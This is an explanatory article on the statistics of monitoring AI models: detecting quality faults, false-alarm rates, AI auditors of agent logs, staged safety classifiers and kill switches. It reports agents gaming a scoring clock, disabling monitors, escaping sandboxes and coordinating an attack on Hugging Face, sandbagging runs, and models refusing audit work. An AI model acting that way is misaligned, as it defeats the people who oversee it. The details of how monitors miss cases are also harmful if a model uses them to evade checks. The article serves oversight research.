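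A method with an AUROC close to 0.9 may still be unsuitable for hourly checks, because AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that would cause far too many false alarms. In both of their papers, Chauvin's group used much stricter rules on live services, which made detection slower and less sensitive.

### Changes that do no harm

A customer who detects a change still doesn't know whether it matters. Parasail's new hardware altered the answers, but nothing suggests that it made them worse. In one case Chauvin and colleagues found, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens.

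In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmless differences trigger an alarm. They ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, and compare how often it picks each option with stored answers from the official service. With 250 requests, which cost $0.003 to $0.048, the test reliably detected when one of 16 current models was substituted for another.

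But the test also raised alarms when the researchers changed only the model's settings. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes, such as adding a neutral opening instruction or lowering the limit on answer length, raised alarms in up to 31% of tests. For DeepSeek's Flash model, an instruction to answer in lower case or in a particular data format raised alarms in at least 99% of tests.

Customers therefore need a second test, on tasks they care about, to decide whether to act on an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues propose running a cheap monitor all the time and starting a more thorough and expensive investigation when it raises an alarm.

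### How long six faults lasted at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of episodes in which its Claude models got worse for some users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) covers March and April 2026. Both show how long harmful changes can last even when the company has full access to the system. The table gives the time from the onset of each fault to its repair. Anthropic mostly doesn't give a separate detection date, so these times are upper limits on the detection delay.

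| Fault | Onset | Repaired or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus 4 and 4.1), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | 3 and 8 days |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 days |
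| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| An instruction made Claude Code's answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic first deployed the correction for the routing fault on 4 September, and it reached the last outside platform two weeks later.

### August and September 2025

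The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the company did not immediately connect them to the change. The share of requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the fault began.

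A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect in an average score. Suppose a model normally solves 70% of a set of tasks, but 50% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and a team would need about a million tasks from before the fault and another million from after it to detect the difference reliably. If 16% are affected, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 tasks from before and 2,600 from after are enough.

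Frequent outside checks might not have helped. With 0.8% of requests going to faulty servers, a monitor that sends one request an hour would reach one about once every five days. Stability Monitor would reach one with about 6 of its 800 requests. Once a faulty server had answered a user, it was also likely to answer that user's follow-up messages, so some users had repeated problems while others saw none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

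The fault that produced wrong characters was easier to recognise because users could see Thai or Chinese text in the middle of an English answer. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes a status notice that Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours before Anthropic rolled back an update to its serving software. The notice's dates match this fault, which lasted until 2 September on Sonnet 4.

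Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow detection. Its evaluations missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred. The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the live service.

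### March and April 2026

The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. An outside monitor that sent fixed prompts to the API would have found nothing, because all three faults were in the software between the user and the model.

In the first of the three changes, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Internal tests had already shown slightly worse results at the lower setting. Most of the 34 days therefore reflect the time it took to learn that users preferred better answers to faster ones, not a failure to detect the effect.

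The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was a real detection failure. The company had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept clearing it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. A test that runs each task without a long break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

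The third change was an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company reversed the change.

Running a wider set of evaluations, like repeating checks, makes a false result by chance more likely. But the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation here.

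### How many tasks reveal a 3-point fall?

Anthropic does not state the success rate from which quality fell. Suppose it was 70% and fell to 67%. To compare two versions of a model on separate sets of independent tasks, a team needs about this many tasks for each version:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the old and new success rates. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. The formula then gives

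n = 6.18 × (0.210 + 0.221) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,960

The team therefore needs roughly 3,000 tasks per version, or 6,000 in total. If it already knew the old version's success rate exactly, it would need only about 1,470 tasks, all on the new version. If the 3% was a relative drop, from 70% to 67.9%, the team would need about 6,000 tasks per version.

Many evaluations are much smaller. With 500 tasks per version, the same test would detect a fall from 70% to 67% only about 27% of the time, so finding no drop before release is weak evidence that quality has not fallen. A team that runs 500 new tasks a day on the live version would take six days to collect 3,000, longer than the instruction about short answers was in place.

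Running both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Suppose that, of all the tasks, 6.5% are solved only by the old version and 3.5% only by the new one. The net fall is still 3 points, but about 690 shared tasks are enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller if answers vary a lot from run to run, because more tasks then switch between success and failure by chance.

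Logs of a model's actions can supply more observations than its final results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying the code before editing it towards editing straight away. A customer could monitor this behaviour without running extra tasks, for example by tracking the number of files the model reads per edit. Tool calls within a session are correlated, so the effective sample size would be smaller than the number of calls. The customer would also have to check whether editing with less reading had made the results worse.

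## What can statistics do when misbehaviour is rare or happens only once?

Sabotage or data theft may occur once in many thousands of interactions, or only once ever, so the operator has few cases to learn from. By comparison, a team that runs 3,000 tasks and finds a 67% success rate has about a thousand failures to count. When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms are also false, because nearly everything the monitor checks is normal.

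### Waiting for the first case

Suppose one in every 10,000 of the assistant's replies is seriously harmful, and the cases are independent. The chance of at least one case in n replies is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each reply independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing misbehaviour, the chance of at least one case in 10,000 replies is only 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 replies, which is 60 hours at 500 replies an hour or about ten months at 100 replies a day.

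The same formula limits what an operator can conclude from seeing no cases. If the true rate were above 3/n, n replies would contain at least one case more than 95% of the time. An operator who sees no cases in n replies can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If a test on 1,000 prompts finds nothing harmful, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 36 harmful replies a day at the assistant's traffic.

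The rule also applies to a monitor's false alarms. A monitor that raises none on 100 harmless runs could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%.

The limit on the rate of harmful replies assumes that the monitor catches all of them. If it catches only half, the limit after n replies with no alarms is 6/n. If we don't know the monitor's recall, we can't infer a limit from the absence of alarms.

Detecting a change in a rare rate takes longer than seeing one case. A CUSUM set to give one false alarm per million replies takes about 67,000 replies, or five and a half days, to detect a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The same calculation gave 1,800 replies for a doubling from 1% to 2%. The 67,000 figure assumes a perfect classifier. If the classifier also flags 1% of normal replies, the doubling raises the overall flag rate only from about 1.01% to 1.02%, and each reply provides about 80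 times less evidence of the change.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the operator wants to catch each harmful reply, and 100 out of a million replies are harmful. A monitor with 98% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% per reply flags 98 of the harmful replies. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal replies, which is 9,999. Only 98 of the 10,097 alarms are real, or about one in 100.

An alarm multiplies the odds that a reply is harmful by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 98 here. This is a likelihood ratio, as in Wald's test. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after an alarm they are about 1 to 102. The same monitor gives very different results at other base rates:

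| Share of replies that are harmful | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Base rates vary widely between models and settings. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test of how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. The probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. On data like these, more than nine in ten of the monitor's alarms would be real, but almost all of them could be false in ordinary use, where the behaviour may be a thousand times rarer.

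A monitor with 98% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is realistic for some tasks. *hacktrace* (2026) reports these figures on programming tasks for its best detector of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing the work. Another detector caught 92% of cases overall at the same false-alarm rate, but only 71% of those where the model could edit the tests that graded it.

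### Raising the threshold

The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss more harmful replies. The next table shows the trade-off for a million replies, of which 100 are harmful. It assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful replies follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful replies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time |
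|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,680 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 180 hours |
| 0.01% | 75 | 100 | 43% | 29 hours |
| 0.001% | 55 | 10 | 85% | 11 hours |

The assistant takes 12 weeks to write a million replies, so the first row requires 20 hours of review a day.

Zibakhsh and colleagues' tests of harmful-content monitors provide a check on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve. With false alarms limited to 5%, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% of harmful content. From that result, the normal curve predicts a catch rate of 63% at a 1% limit, and the measured rate was 61%. The curve may fit badly at far stricter limits, which depend on the most extreme scores.

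Reviewers' time often determines the threshold. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from monitoring its internal coding agents. If the assistant's operator could review thirty alarms a week, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.03%. Under the same assumptions, about seven of the thirty alarms would be real, and the monitor would miss almost a fifth of the harmful replies.

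Ten minutes may also be far too short. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), machine-learning researchers struggled to find faults deliberately put into experiments, even with about 90 minutes per experiment, an AI-written audit and an AI assistant. At 90 minutes each, the alarms in the first row would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

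### AI auditors reading agent logs

AI models can do much of this reading, and *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well they do it. The study used MALT, a collection of agent logs published by METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents had worked on software and research tasks. MALT includes 103 runs in which agents cheated without prompting, 1,505 runs of prompted sandbagging (deliberate underperformance or sabotage), and 1,014 runs that people had checked and found harmless.

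Hall and Thompson gave the logs to five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, with a prompt close to METR's original. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports catch rates of 98% for reward hacking by GPT-5 and 71% to 81% for sandbagging, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

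That last ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. With 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, it implies that about 3.3% of runs involved misbehaviour. If only one run in 10,000 did, the same auditor would raise about 500 false alarms for every misbehaving run it caught. MALT can't be used to estimate the true base rate, because METR found many of the cheating runs by searching for suspicious words and unusual scores.

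The 98% is also uncertain. With about 100 examples of cheating, the monitor missed about two, and the true recall could easily be 93%. In METR's own test, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate. GPT-5 was the best model in that test too, so the result probably depends on details of the setup.

AI monitors sometimes miss cases that are obvious to a person. METR describes an agent that was asked to make a program run faster and made the scoring program's clock run 1,000 times slower. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised its legitimate improvements.

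The sandbagging results may overstate how well monitors would detect real sabotage. METR produced those runs by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR considers many of these examples obvious and found no severe sandbagging that occurred naturally. The monitors detected less of the sandbagging when they could not see the agents' reasoning, and a careful saboteur might look like a weaker model.

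Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the logs at all. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) also reports refusals on 14 unsafe runs. Refusals leave the operator without a score, often for the runs where a score matters most.

MALT is also too small to test the false-alarm rates that rare misbehaviour requires. Even if an auditor raised no alarms on the 1,014 harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, that rate has to be about 0.01% for half of all alarms to be real. Showing this takes about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. METR's other 8,229 runs, which it presumes harmless, aren't reliable enough to add to the test because METR estimates that 6% of them are mislabelled.

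Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are not good enough where an operator must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If the auditor flags a share a of all runs, with recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of runs with misbehaviour is

(a − f) / (r − f)

For example, if the auditor flags 7% of runs, with f at 5% and r at 98%, the estimate is (7 − 5)/(98 − 5), or about 2.2%. If f was measured on 1,014 harmless runs, the uncertainty in f alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way, however many new runs the auditor reads. That margin of error is acceptable for behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs, but it makes the estimate useless for behaviour that occurs in 0.01%.

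### When there is only one act

A CUSUM for a doubled flag rate accumulates about 7 nats of evidence over 1,800 replies. But an agent that deletes a company's only backup does so once, and the operator gains nothing by waiting for a second deletion. Some acts also keep the operator from getting later evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes agents at OpenAI that silenced safety alerts or removed a monitor while doing ordinary engineering work.

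The monitor then has to check whether this particular action is acceptable before the action takes effect. OpenAI requires such a check, called Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding agent Codex.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an alarm must provide 9.2 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9,999) to make harm as likely as not. An alarm from a monitor with 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate provides 4.6 nats, half of that. The rest has to come from a more informative score.

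Some evidence can come from earlier steps in the same run. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* includes a rule that flags a run when suspicion builds up. In the paper's tests, this rule added eight detections and one false positive. Such evidence helps only if the agent does something suspicious before the harmful step.

The monitor can also use evidence beyond the agent's own account. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged 40 runs using only the task description, the agent's log and the result. It did worse than chance, missing 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the legitimate runs. It lacked information such as the events recorded by the host computer and how the grading program had arrived at the score.

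In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), reviewers who saw only the final submissions missed 33 of 505 runs that involved reward hacking (6.5%). Reading more of a run's history helped reveal questionable choices, but did not always settle whether the resulting method supported the scientific claim.

An agent that fails honestly can look much like one that cheats, so a monitor tested only against successful runs may have a misleadingly low false-alarm rate. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately, and finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling honest failures from reward hacking.

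A second check on each alarm can also add evidence. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the first monitor's false alarms, it reduces a false-alarm rate of 1% to 0.01%. But two models that read the same log may make the same mistakes, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms. The second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as a record of which files changed.

### Weighing false alarms against harm

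No fixed false-alarm rate suits every action, because some mistakes cost much more than others. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful given all the evidence, H the harm if the operator lets it proceed, and C the cost of stopping a harmless action. The operator should stop the action if

q × H > (1 − q) × C

which is the same as q > C / (C + H).

Suppose an agent asks to delete a storage folder. One such request in 10,000 would destroy data worth $50,000, and holding a harmless request for a person to check costs $20. The operator should hold any request whose probability of harm is above 0.04% (20 / 50,020).

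Before the monitor scores the request, the probability of misbehaviour is 0.01%, too low to justify a check. If a monitor with 98% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 1%, which is 24 times the threshold for a check. The operator should therefore hold the request, even though the alarm is probably false. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.0002%, and the agent can go ahead.

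For every 10,000 requests, the average costs are:

| Policy | Cost of false alarms | Cost of lost data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every request | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Check every request | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Check only after an alarm | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful request. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the third policy costs about $27,500, and better reviewers would save far more than a better monitor.

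The best threshold depends on the harm. With the score distributions assumed earlier, the best false-alarm rate for a loss of $50,000 is about 0.6%, which gives 97% recall. If the data were worth $500, the best rate would be about 0.02%, with 79% recall. An operator can also reduce H, for instance by keeping deleted folders for a month.

For behaviour that continues, H is only the harm done while the operator waits for more evidence. If the assistant's flag rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, waiting for another 100 replies adds one extra flagged reply on average. Waiting is usually worthwhile if a flagged reply does little damage and taking the assistant offline is expensive. If an action is irreversible, waiting risks the whole loss, so the operator should hold the action while collecting more evidence.

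### Pooling many copies

A company that runs many copies of a model can collect rare cases faster by combining their records. If 100 copies each write 500 replies an hour, together they produce 30,000 replies in 36 minutes, while one copy would take 60 hours. Combining records shortens the time to detection but doesn't reduce the number of harmful acts before it. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, those 30,000 replies contain three harmful ones on average, whether they come from one copy or 100.

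Pooling logs can also reveal misbehaviour that no single log shows. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that auditors miss these failures when they judge each agent's log separately. For example, a person could split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

A hundred copies of a model rarely provide a hundred times as much information as one. They have the same weights, so a prompt that makes one copy misbehave will often make the others misbehave too. Running 1,000 copies on one prompt may reveal almost nothing about the next prompt, because the results are correlated, like those of repeated requests from one user.

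Copies can also influence each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate through a shared message board. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

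If an operator observed 1,200 isolated agents and saw no attacks, the rule of three would put the attack rate below 0.25%. That limit no longer applies once agents can recruit each other. In this incident, 58% of the agents on the board took part. The operator has to treat such a group as closer to one observation than to 1,200, and monitor contact between agents as well as each agent's actions.

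Problems that affect only a small group are also hard to see in pooled figures. Suppose the assistant serves 100 customers with equal traffic, and the flag rate for one customer jumps from 1% to 10%. The overall rate rises only to 1.09%. A CUSUM on the pooled stream, set to raise one false alarm per million replies, takes about 70,000 replies, or almost six days, to detect this. A separate CUSUM for each customer, with the same setting, detects it after about 70 replies to that customer, which takes 14 hours. Together, the 100 monitors still raise only one false alarm per million replies, because each covers just 1% of the traffic.

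If the flag rate doubles for every customer at once, the pooled monitor detects the change much sooner, after about 1,800 replies. The separate monitors would typically raise their first alarm only after tens of thousands of replies across the whole service. The operator can run both kinds, with slightly higher thresholds to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

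## How fast do the monitors that AI developers run act?

AI developers check their models' behaviour at four points: before an action takes effect, while the model is writing, minutes after it finishes, and when reviewing days or weeks of records. Earlier checks can prevent more harm but are based on less evidence.

| When the check acts | What it can observe | What it can still prevent | Main cost |
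|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | The planned action and the steps so far | The whole action | The agent waits, and false alarms block useful work |
| While the model writes | The request and the output so far | The rest of the output | Computation on every token |
| Minutes later | The complete record, including what each action did | Later steps and repeats | Another model reads long logs, and people review its alerts |
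| Over days | Rates across many records | Future cases | Harm continues while evidence builds up |

### Before an action takes effect

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read files, edit some of them and run local commands. In the default mode, it has to ask the user before it does anything outside the sandbox. Auto-Review, which OpenAI requires for internal use, gives that decision to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without any approval. Auto-Review examined the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and asked the user three times, compared with the 720 requests the user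 would have received in the default mode.

Fewer interruptions can also make the system safer, because users who get tired of approving harmless requests may switch to a mode that has no restrictions. But a low refusal rate doesn't show that the decisions were right, since some of the seven refused actions may have been harmless and some of the 713 approved ones harmful.

Checking each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model's instructions allowed it to post its results only to an internal channel. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted the results on a public website.

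OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole run. If the run seems to be moving toward bypassing a restriction, the monitor pauses it and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. In this test, such a monitor would have had an hour of failed attempts to analyse before the harmful step. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged all the actions they missed to be minor.

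### While the model is writing

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers can stop a reply partway through. They screen for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), especially attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the reply as the model wrote it.

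*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of live requests, which would be about 46 refusals a day at the assistant's 12,000 daily replies. The 2026 successor refused 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month, which would be six a day at the same volume.

The original's second classifier read the reply without the prompt, so an attacker could evade it by asking the model to use harmless code words for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic fixed this with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, but this needed a larger model and 50% more compute. The company then turned to two-stage checking to reduce the compute needed.

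### A cheap screen and a slower check

In two-stage checking, a cheap screen reads every reply, and a slower, more accurate model reads only the replies the screen flags. Suppose an assistant writes a million replies, of which 100 are harmful. The screen takes 0.03 seconds per reply and flags 99% of harmful replies and 5% of normal ones. The slower model takes two seconds per reply and costs 20 times as much, but it catches 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal ones.

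| | Slow model reads everything | Screen first, then slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the slow model reads | 1,000,000 | About 50,000 |
| Computing cost | 100% | 10% |
| Average delay per reply | 2 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Delay for a reply that the screen flags | 2 seconds | 2.03 seconds |
| Harmful replies caught | 95 | 94 or 95 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 50 to 1,000 |

It is acceptable for the screen to flag 5% of normal replies because a flag only sends the reply to the slow model. After the slow model's check, about 50 false alarms remain if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, and up to 1,000 if both models misjudge the same replies.

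The average delay mostly reflects harmless replies. Almost every harmful reply goes to the slow model and takes the full 2.03 seconds. Two-stage checking therefore saves money and speeds up normal service, but it doesn't detect harm any sooner. Unless the operator holds the text back, the user can read it during those two seconds.

Anthropic's first two-stage system used a screen that cost about a third as much as the second model and passed on about 10% of traffic. Compared with running the second model on everything, the cost is roughly

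1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

The screen accounts for 77% of that, so the next reduction had to come from a screen that needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on the internal activity of the model writing the reply. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe therefore adds almost nothing to the total. It passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues measured the same eightfold reduction.

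The next table compares the four systems. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Live requests refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Two stages, small model as the screen | 28 | 0.036% | 9 |
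| Two stages, probe as the screen | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The first row shows a newer version of the original design. It already refused far fewer requests than the 0.38% reported in 2025, so most of the drop in refusals did not come from two-stage checking. The saving in computation is much clearer. If this version increased computation by 23%, as the original did, the final system increases it by less than 1%.

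The last column is based on very few cases. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 on the earlier two-stage system. If the two systems were equally resistant, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the reply, so their results don't show how many harmful tokens a user could read before the flag. The probe's design suggests a short delay, because its training averages the score over 16 tokens to keep a single odd token from stopping a harmless reply.

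### Minutes after the work is done

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls, and sends suspicious cases to people. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of the traffic, and the rest comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups.

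Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many of them from tests in which staff deliberately provoked misbehaviour. In one real case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it, splitting one attempt into small steps so that none looked suspicious alone. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the behaviour, and changing them made similar cases less frequent.

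No real session reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. By the rule of three, that would put the rate below about three in ten million if the monitor missed nothing, but OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but those were cases people had noticed. It also made no mistakes on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, although OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

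The 30 minutes begin when the session ends, so the delay for a particular action can be much longer. If an agent works for three hours and does something harmful in the first minute, the review may come three and a half hours later. Tarre reports that OpenAI wants to shorten the delay because faster reviews would be more useful for security, and might eventually let the monitor check actions before they happen.

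By October 2026, OpenAI had moved closer to real-time monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a newer system that reviews internal Codex traffic and the training runs of the strongest models. The reviews happen at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI plans to run these checks at least every 30 minutes. With checks 30 minutes apart, an action at a random moment would wait 15 minutes on average for the next one.

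Other traffic gets this review only if a low-compute screen of probes flags it. Such a screen may miss a type of misbehaviour that its designers never saw, and the later stages can't recover what it discards. OpenAI therefore also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that the screen doesn't flag.

This sample will eventually reveal a new kind of misbehaviour that the screen misses, but slowly. If the screen misses every case and the next stage always recognises them, 59 cases must occur for a 95% chance of sampling at least one. If the misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, that takes about 590,000 runs.

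Reading this much material takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors (TechSpot, 2026). Anthropic's final classifier system uses much less, but it checks for a narrow range of content, while OpenAI's monitor has to track what an agent did and why.

### Over days

Checks on trends reuse the results of the faster checks, so they need little extra computation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks the number of misalignment flags during a training run. Staff use the trend to investigate how training is affecting the model and to help decide whether to continue.

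OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months amount to between six and seven a day. If that rate doubled, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm a year would detect the change in a little over two days. This estimate assumes that alerts arrive independently. Alerts from deliberate tests come in bursts, so the operator would first have to remove them.

A trend check is useful for finding a faulty instruction or a bad training run, but it can't prevent the acts it counts.

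### From alarm to halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxes during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. For this research work, it has built a central system, Control Room, to stop jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identification number, and that the servers running the models check with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders a halt, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse every request.

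The halt takes at most 35 seconds because the servers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. The delay can matter when many agents work in parallel, because 1,200 agents do almost 12 hours' worth of work in 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the job's own program may keep running after the halt, although it can't get any more output from the model.

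The 35 seconds are a response time, counted from when a person or a monitor orders the halt. They don't include the time taken to notice the problem or decide what to do.

In September 2026, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

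Detection therefore took about a tenth of the total time. An instant alert would have saved 15 minutes, whereas an automatic halt within 35 seconds of the alert would have saved almost two and a half hours.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted longer, and OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed timeline. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. They got out of their sandboxes through an internal server that supplied software packages, and they also used the server as a message board.

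| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took control of the package server | Received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | Received another alert, found the takeover and shut the server down |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet by a new route on 8 July | Resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
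| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained further access to OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert about that activity |
| 20 July | | Linked its agents to the break-in and began containment |

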